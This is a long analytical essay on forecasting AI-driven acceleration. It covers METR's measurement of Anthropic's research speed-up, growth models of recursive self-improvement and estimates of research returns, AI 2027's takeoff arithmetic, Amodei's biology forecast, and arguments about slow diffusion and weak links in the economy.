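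The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours reports that, after METR published its study, Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it had crossed this threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

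### Why staff said 12 and METR found 2

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. That was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for each person is not the same as a gain for the company.

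The two figures also have different baselines. The staff compared working with AI to working without it, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period when its researchers were already using AI. Even accurate answers from the staff could therefore be higher than METR's figure.

But there are good reasons to think the answers are too high. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. In February, METR (2026) published follow-up results suggesting that newer AI tools save time. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, but warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

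Reported gains also depend on the question. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents reported a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who probably had the earlier trial in mind, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

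Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR said the results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, and said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The baselines differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in METR's results suggests that research sped up in a single quarter by anywhere near the gap between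 them.

METR's Thomas Kwa thinks the amount of code is still some evidence of how productive researchers are. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning or reading results. If AI made coding instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, which would double both their output and the amount of code they use. But they actually merged 8 times as much code, so either some of it had little value or coding can partly replace the other work. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR dispute his assumptions and conclusion.

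If each researcher were 12 times as productive, the CES function with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 would give 1.85 times the output, close to METR's measured 1.9. But if the true gain per researcher is 3.6 times, an elasticity of 1 also gives 1.9. We therefore can't infer the elasticity from METR's figure unless we also know the true gain.

Anthropic's models also improve because the company trains them with more compute, and METR found that the growth in compute had not accelerated. If compute used to provide half of the progress, as Scott Alexander roughly estimates for the field, research must have sped up 2.8 times for overall progress to speed up 1.9 times. Getting that research speedup from 12 times the labour requires an elasticity of about 0.8.

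These explanations fit the same data but imply different effects from further progress. Suppose better models double each researcher's productivity again. Output rises by only about 4 percent in the first case, with a gain of 12 and an elasticity of 0.5, but by 41 percent in the case with a gain of 3.6 and an elasticity of 1. Whether such gains compound depends on how much each one helps with developing the next model.

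### Checking a scenario's speed-up

A scenario should specify which inputs stay fixed and should not allocate any of them twice. For example, the copies of GPT-2030 on its training cluster were worth about 225,000 people working around the clock under the finished-task conversion, or roughly a million working ordinary hours. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 1,000 times as much labour. But those copies would occupy the whole cluster, leaving no compute for experiments.

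Suppose the company runs AI researchers on half of the cluster and experiments on the other half. Compared with when its 1,000 human researchers used the whole cluster for experiments, it has 500 times as much labour but half as much compute for experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, it makes no more progress than before. Using only 5 percent of the cluster for AI researchers would give it 50 times the original labour and 95 percent of the original compute for experiments, resulting in 1.9 times as much progress.

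The scenario should also state the elasticity and show the results at other values. With 5 percent of the cluster, the company's output rises 1.9-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, about 7-fold at 1 and 16-fold at 2. Since Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall on both sides of 1, a conclusion that depends on a 16-fold speed-up needs separate evidence that labour can replace compute that easily. If the writer expects AI to choose better experiments, the scenario should include an estimate of how much more informative each experiment would be, because this can matter more than the elasticity.

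Finally, a writer has to distinguish the gain per person from the whole company's speed-up. The factor of 12 from Anthropic's polls is, at most, an estimate of how much labour AI adds. The factor of 2 from METR's study measures how much faster the company's models improve on well-specified tasks. A scenario that uses 12 as the present pace of AI research would fit 12 years of progress at the old rate into one year, while METR's evidence supports about two.

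## Testing the feedback loop behind claims of fast takeoff

If AI doubles the pace of a company's research, the pace could then stay constant. Arguments for a fast takeoff also depend on each improvement in AI making the next one come sooner.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

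The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. His premises, in simplified form, are:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is AI at the human level, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be AI far beyond that, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

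The third premise needs the most support. Chalmers suggested that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

An invented example shows why he needed something like this. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every system builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

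Proportionate gains rule out that example, but they don't guarantee acceleration. If every machine is 10 percent better than the last and takes a year to design, AI improves by 10 percent a year indefinitely. Whether progress speeds up depends on how the size of each gain and the design time change from one machine to the next, and neither argument includes numbers for these.

### A growth equation for the loop

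Several recent models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do with a given amount of computing, L is research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 the speedup is smaller. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

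While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

What matters is therefore whether λ is larger than β. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the *returns to software research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 under the same condition.)

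The table shows the result for λ = 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 |

In every row, AI keeps building better AI, but ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take more than four times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.25. A modest error in estimating r can therefore change the forecast from an accelerating takeoff to a slowing one.

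### Estimating r from human research

No AI has yet done all of its own research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did the research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles twice a year while the number of researchers doubles once, r is 2.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects efficiency doubling times from several fields. The computing needed to run image-recognition systems at a fixed level of performance halved about every 15 months. For language models, the computing needed for training halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months. The last figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so the paper settles on an efficiency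 doubling time of about 6 months for language models.

This choice matters because r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that staff at frontier AI companies grows roughly 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. With that growth rate, r is 1.6 if efficiency doubles every six months, 1.2 if it doubles every eight months, and 0.6 if it doubles every 15 months. The last figure combines old image-recognition results with recent hiring, so it isn't a serious estimate, but it shows how easily r can fall below 1.

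Karthik Tadepalli, who wrote that paper, also compared published estimates. They include a survey of estimation methods by three Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), which tried the methods on computer chess. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) later made two more estimates for Epoch AI. Another comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

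| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

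Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Ten doublings together take 2.5 times as long as the first at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and about 18,000 times as long at the bottom. The six rows also overlap in their data, so they are not independent evidence that r is around 1.

These estimates may be too low. They mostly measure how much less compute is needed to reach an old level of performance, and Eth and Davidson argue that new abilities may have contributed even more to progress. Staff numbers may also overstate the growth of research effort if many new employees don't do research.

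But other problems make the estimates too high. Experiments used increasing amounts of computing over the same years, so counting only researchers attributes to them progress that the computing made possible. Some gains may also depend on scale. In one study that Tadepalli cites, researchers retrained old model designs with and without later innovations. Most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger, and only about a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale. Counting that part alone would put r at about 0.1. This is probably too low for companies that already train very large models, but it shows how little agreement there is on the numerator.

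### Ceilings, experiments and training runs

Even a high r can't produce a large explosion if software is already close to the best the hardware allows, so Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate how far software could still improve. One of them said in a LessWrong comment that the estimate came from asking people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's, then having others review the answers. He called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations.

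They forecast about a 60 percent chance that, once AI automates AI research, software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would fit in more than ten. Since the comment concedes that the limits could be much further away, the 20 percent figure may be too low, though a wider range of possible limits would also include some that stop the process sooner.

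In the growth equation, uncertainty about the limit affects how far a fast takeoff goes much more than how long it lasts. At r = 1.25, five doublings of software efficiency take 3.9 times as long as the first, ten take 5.8 times as long, and twenty take 7.2 times as long. If the limit is twenty doublings instead of ten, software ends up a thousand times more efficient, but reaching the limit takes only 25 percent longer.

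A compute bottleneck changes r itself. Suppose that over some period software efficiency doubled four times, the number of researchers doubled three times and the computing used for experiments doubled five times. Counting only researchers gives an r of 1.33. If researchers and computing contribute equally, research effort really doubled four times, so r is 1. And if computing then stops growing, each doubling of AI labour raises research effort by only half a doubling, so the r that matters for the loop is 0.5. (All these numbers are invented, and the bottleneck is tighter still if labour replaces compute less easily than this assumes.)

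Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments that the same chips can run, both inputs grow and r returns to 1. The savings disappear if useful experiments must be as large as the newest models, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model.

Better judgment about which experiments to run would help, but possibly less than people expect. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates research in which a more intelligent researcher picks promising hypotheses more often but takes just as long to test each one. In this simulation, a researcher who always picks the best hypothesis can progress at most ten times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. That limit may not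 hold if intelligence also leads to better hypotheses or faster tests, which the simulation doesn't allow.

Ord examines another delay, the time each cycle of the loop takes, which he calls the *generation time*. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, and for any r above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date. But AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. If that takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit before any date, so the curve never becomes vertical, however large each improvement is.

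Growth can still be faster than exponential. If capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, progress is accelerating, but capability never becomes infinite if the pattern continues. Ord expects an explosion would more likely have three phases. Progress would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a much higher but steady exponential rate once that time can't fall further, and finally level off near some ceiling.

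This weakens fast-takeoff claims that rely on the curve itself to show that superintelligence arrives almost at once. Progress could still be fast without accelerating. Ord points out that AI research running at a steady ten times its human pace would bring a decade of progress every year.

### While people still do some of the research

The calculation with r assumes that AI does all AI research. Tadepalli asks whether the loop could sustain itself earlier, while people still do some tasks. In his model, efficiency (research per unit of compute) and capability (the share of tasks AI can do) each have their own r, and both have to exceed 1.

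If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do become the bottleneck. If AI can do more tasks but efficiency stays the same, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks without gaining any AI labour.

His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of cases, and learning its true rate of progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

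To estimate capability, Tadepalli converts METR's time horizons into the share of research tasks a model can do. He makes the bold assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a horizon of one working month takes 3.8 doublings, which would automate about 97 percent of the remaining work. If models succeed less often on untidy research than on METR's tasks, as Naam argues, the true share is lower.

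His model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. His figures for staff and efficiency come from different years. If AI could choose research directions better than any person, the model would count that only as an efficiency gain, which could make an explosion look harder.

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency. Tadepalli says they focus on directly measuring how strongly one part of the feedback loop responds to another, whereas he derives the responses from a model of research tasks. His method needs more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. Their method is closer to what a company would need to find out whether its own loop can sustain itself.

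### What 25 researchers disagreed about

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer. They disagreed about whether there was already a clear path to automated research and about what would happen afterwards.

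Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One professor thought of automated research as an enormous search through design choices and knew of nothing that would stop it. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

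Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. In 15, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. In 16 interviews, researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself.

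Participants offered different explanations for the split between labs and universities. People at the companies said they had seen many sceptical arguments fail over the previous few years. More sceptical participants noted that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors, and some company researchers said that believers tend to leave academia for the labs. Any of these could be true, so the split is weak evidence about who is right.

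We also can't tell from the interviews how many of the researchers thought r was above 1. The interviews' definition of an intelligence explosion included AI improving "faster and better than the last time", but also "exponential growth", which is what happens at r = 1, so a researcher could accept the possibility with either in mind. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts don't represent the field.

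### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the hypothesis haven't adequately supported its growth assumptions. The hypothesis requires the intelligence of self-improving systems to grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds that of people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments don't provide.

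He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only linear improvement in performance, such as the ratings of chess programs.

The point about chess depends on the scale. Ord notes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning, so a steady gain in rating is exponential growth in those odds. We don't know which scale better corresponds to intelligence, so the chess record supports neither side. Ord adds that some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that a model is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test.

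The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the question either, because r already takes it into account. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. That is about 4.2 doublings of research effort over some four decades, during which density doubled roughly 21 times. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, so returns can diminish a great deal and still leave r well above 1. Chip companies also spent far more on equipment over that period, so 5 overstates what researchers achieved alone.

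Neither reply provides the evidence Thorstad asks for, but the estimates of r provide some, and they make an accelerating loop a serious possibility. However, they come from human research over a limited range, so his objection still applies to anyone who extends them across many further doublings. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, because whether growth eventually explodes depends on returns along the whole path. Measurements of part of that path can't confirm or rule out an explosion without an assumption about the rest.

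### Where AI 2027's takeoff gets its speed

AI 2027's takeoff forecast combines its assumed speed-ups with estimates of how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next. It estimates about 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 more to the superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to full superintelligence.

The table shows how long each stage takes if the speed-up rises by a steady percentage with each year's worth of progress. In the last column, the speed-up stays at 25 once AI reaches SAR.

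| Stage | Years for people alone | Assumed speed-up | Time if the speed-up rises | Time if it stops at 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 46 months |

With the assumed speed-ups, research that would take humans 118 years takes about ten months. If the speed-up never exceeds 25 times, the same research takes about five years, and most of the difference comes from the last stage.

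The forecasters did allow for diminishing returns, since each gap would take humans about five times as long as the one before. The later stages get shorter only because the assumed speed-ups grow by a larger factor. The acceleration therefore depends on the speed-ups of 250 and 2,000, which describe systems that nobody has observed. A reader who doubts those two figures can reject the takeoff in AI 2027 while still accepting the first two milestones and the human timescales.

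The AI Futures Project now has some evidence about the start of the process. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI already makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of AI 2027. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for a SAR moved to February 2027. The date became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the remaining futures had a steeper rise after May than the one they inferred.

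Updating on such a surprise is reasonable, but the futures they kept come from a model that had just predicted poorly, and they don't know why it failed. A speed-up of 1.7 measures only how much AI helps now, so we can't infer from it whether later doublings will come faster or slower.

Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year "conditional on a software-only singularity". The condition is that the loop accelerates on software alone, so the model can help estimate how long such a takeoff would last, but it can't be evidence that one will happen.

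### Running a scenario with r below 1

A writer whose scenario relies on the loop should state the value of r, which data it comes from, and whether those data include the growth in computing for experiments. The writer should also state how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and then repeat the calculation with r below 1, because most published ranges include such values.

Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months when humans do the research, and research becomes five times as fast on the day AI takes it over. The fivefold speed-up is an invented figure. The first doubling after the takeover then takes 1.2 months, and the equation with λ = 1 gives the times for later doublings.

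| r | Five doublings (32-fold gain) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold gain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 4.6 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 8.7 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 37 months | About 100 years |

If the scenario needs only a 32-fold gain within a year, it still works at r = 0.8. The initial jump in research speed is enough, even though progress slows from then on and is almost back to its old pace by the tenth doubling. A thousandfold gain within a year needs an r of at least 1, and anyone whose argument depends on such a gain has to defend that value.

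The generation time needs the same check. At r = 1.25, the tenth doubling would take about ten days. If training and testing limit the company to one doubling a month, ten doublings take a little over ten months instead of seven. The thousandfold gain still arrives within the year, but reaching the twentieth doubling would take another ten months instead of less than two.

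## From capable models to effects on science and the economy

Even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would cure diseases or raise pay only if people used the better AI and that use changed what laboratories and companies produce.

Sarma and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, a capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built the model. In the second, people have built it into widely used products or ways of working. In the third, it has large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics.

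The stages can be far apart in time. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because software spreads quickly and very capable AI might help with its own deployment. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. But that figure belongs to the second stage, and we can't tell from it how much more those users produced.

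A scenario can jump from the first stage to the third in one sentence. An invented example is "in 2030 AI will do legal research better than lawyers, so law firms will cut most of their junior staff that year". The first half is about a capability. The second half follows only if someone builds a product that firms trust with clients' documents, firms buy it, and partners then decide to employ fewer people instead of taking on more cases. Any of these steps could take years.

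Some conclusions depend on fewer stages than others. A warning about hacking can be sound without wide deployment, because an AI that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if only one group has it. A forecast of mass unemployment depends on all three stages.

### Steinhardt's three obstacles

Steinhardt named three obstacles to using GPT-2030's labour. Its skills would differ from a person's, so it would be worse at some tasks. Many tasks need experiments, which take time and computing power. And it could do only a few human-equivalent days of work before someone had to steer it. At five times human speed, it would need steering every several hours.

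He turned these obstacles into a test of which tasks GPT-2030 would affect most. Those tasks would use its strongest skills, need only data that it can collect quickly, and either split into parts that it does reliably or come with an automatic check on the result.

Mathematics passes easily because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof, so Steinhardt expected it to speed up most. Machine-learning research passes only in part, because people would still choose the experiments. He thought a graduate student in that field in 2030 might have the resources of a professor with several strong students today. Social science passes when most of the work is finding and labelling sources that are already online.

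Steinhardt's forecast for mathematics depends on how well GPT-2030 can prove theorems, which he was unsure about. He gave it a 50 percent chance of beating the median member of one university's mathematics faculty at proving five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal. Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving, and no program can mark that decision right or wrong. His test is therefore better evidence for a large increase in the number of proofs than for his claim that GPT-2030 could automate almost all mathematics research.

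### The same test on a new drug

Suppose a team wants to develop a drug for a disease of old age. GPT-2030 might have the right skills, since AI was already superhuman at some work with proteins when Steinhardt wrote. But the team can't collect data quickly. Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments can take days or weeks on cells, months on animals, and years on people. A clinical trial checks the result, but far too late to guide a model that needs feedback every few hours.

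Suppose the project needs four rounds of animal experiments, each with three months of planning and analysis and nine months in the laboratory. People would need four years. If AI does the planning and analysis 100 times as fast, that work takes less than four days instead of twelve months, but the project still takes three years. Making the AI another ten times faster saves about three more days.

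Choosing better experiments would help much more. If AI needed two rounds instead of four, the project would take about 18 months.

AI could also pursue many drugs at once, so discoveries might come ten times as often even if each took years. But ten times as many projects would take ten times as many animals, rooms and technicians, unless with AI each discovery took fewer experiments.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

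Amodei accepts that experiments are slow, yet he expects AI to transform biology within a decade. His argument has six steps:

1. AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It works alone for days or weeks, can direct people and laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.
2. How much this speeds up a field depends on the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much extra intelligence adds when other inputs stay the same.
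3. A few discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Scientists make about one of them a year.
4. The returns to intelligence are high for these discoveries, so AI could make them at least ten times as often.
5. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.
6. AI would therefore bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

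Amodei calls the AI in the first step a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he wrote that it might arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). A later arrival wouldn't affect the argument, because he counts his 5 to 10 years from when the AI exists.

To explain the second step, he notes that an air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots. Other factors can similarly limit what extra intelligence achieves, and he lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require experiments on live animals.

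The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Amodei points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often had little money, and many of the discoveries don't depend on one another.

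These are good reasons to think that ingenuity matters, but they don't establish a factor of ten. A scientist who makes one famous discovery may get a better laboratory and better students, which help with the next one. A list of discoveries that came late leaves out the ideas that looked just as promising and then failed. A stronger test would be to train a model only on papers published before some date, ask it for the best unexplored ideas, and count how many later worked.

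The fifth step matters almost as much. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half keeps its old pace, a tenfold increase in major discoveries would make biology advance 5.5 times as fast. Five to ten years would then produce roughly 28 to 55 years of progress. That would still be extraordinary, but Amodei's figure requires the other half to speed up tenfold too.

Much of that other half is testing treatments on people. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he assumes a very effective drug would need about a year. That estimate is least convincing for ageing. His list of what AI might achieve includes doubling the human lifespan to 150 years, which no trial could observe within a decade. Researchers would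 need a quick measurement that reliably predicts how long people will live, and Amodei guesses this may be the most important thing still missing.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both imply a speed-up of at least 100 times. The two views are consistent because he assumes that each experiment takes a fixed time but that very many can run in parallel. In the drug example, no project would finish in the first year, but thousands could finish in the third if the laboratories existed.

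### The case for slow diffusion

A response in Arena Magazine praised Amodei's essay but asked what it would take for any country to realise these benefits on his timescale. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would answer that such benefits usually take a long time to arrive.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion, as Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. It holds that this would be true even if AI could improve itself, so a fast takeoff would shorten only the first part of a long process.

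Narayanan reported, in slides published by the World Bank, that at an earlier stage of adoption about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive. Counting users therefore makes AI's role in the economy look more than ten times as large as counting hours does.

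Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows innovation. In his view, AI can no longer improve just by learning from the internet. It has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies". The first few years might look much the same whether or not AI later turns out to be different from them.

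How much a company must change to use AI also depends on the kind of AI. Factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and machines to get the most from electricity. The AI Amodei describes can read email, join calls and take instructions like a remote employee, so a company that already manages remote employees might need to change much less. The AI would still need permission to do work that the law reserves for licensed people.

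Slow diffusion is also a weaker objection when the developer is the user. An AI company can start using its own model as soon as it is ready, although its research has its own bottlenecks. A criminal group that uses AI to hack doesn't have to wait for its victims to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts about the whole economy.

### Weak links

Even if every company adopted AI, growth could be modest, because AI might leave some essential tasks unchanged. The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks *weak links*, because a production process, like a chain, depends on its weakest part. For example, a restaurant with perfect accounts, menus and advertising still can't serve more dinners than its cooks can make.

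The CES function used for labour and compute also works here, with different tasks as the inputs. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it gives the same result as Amdahl's law.

In the table, p is the share of the economy that AI makes more productive, and s is how many times more productive that share becomes. The last column spreads the unlimited gain evenly over ten years.

| Share of the economy (p) | Output if s = 10 | Output if s is unlimited | Extra growth per year |
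| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.2 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 | 7.2 percent |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 | 26 percent |

Increasing the gain from tenfold to unlimited makes little difference until AI reaches most of the economy. A scenario that describes ever more intelligent AI without specifying which tasks it takes over therefore leaves out the more important factor, which is how much of the economy AI reaches.

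Defenders of explosive growth can reply that AI will also automate the weak links. Robots could cook the dinners, for example. If the automated share rises from 90 to 99 percent, the limit on output rises from 10 times to 100 times, so decades of modest growth could come before a very large jump. Output could also rise more than the table shows if the elasticity were higher, meaning that people switched more of their spending to whatever AI makes cheap.

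Economists' estimates differ partly because of their assumptions about the weak links. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reviews several of these estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, a condition that would remove most weak links. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming realistic near-term adoption. Neither estimate is much help in predicting the effects of a country of geniuses that can do all remote work but no physical work.

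### Early signs in the job market

Karger and colleagues also review studies of whether AI is already affecting jobs, and the results are mixed. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, after generative AI had spread. They found limited effects on older workers and in less exposed fields.

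Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. If firms were replacing young staff with AI, we would expect a larger decline at firms that use it, so weaker demand or some other change may be responsible.

Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. This is consistent with the other studies, because a decline among young workers in a few occupations can be too small to show up in figures for the whole economy.

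These studies are evidence against the claim that AI had already transformed work by 2025. They provide much less evidence about a model like the one Amodei describes, which could do everything a remote employee does, because no company has been able to use one.

### Which world does the model arrive in?

Steinhardt described a model from 2030 and then considered how it would affect research and security. People would have spent the years before 2030 using weaker models, though it's easy to imagine the 2030 model arriving in the world of 2023.

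If society adapts in the years before a future model arrives, imagining that model's effect on today's institutions exaggerates the disruption. To use invented numbers, suppose a hacker with GPT-2030 could break into 1,000 of today's companies. If those companies use the models of 2028 and 2029 to find and fix most of their security flaws, the hacker might be able to break into only 200 of them by 2030.

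If adaptation lags, the same method understates the shock. The companies might connect far more of their systems to AI agents without improving security, leaving 3,000 of them open to attack. Unused capabilities can also accumulate. If a licensing rule keeps AI out of a profession for five years, removing the rule could bring five years of change at once.

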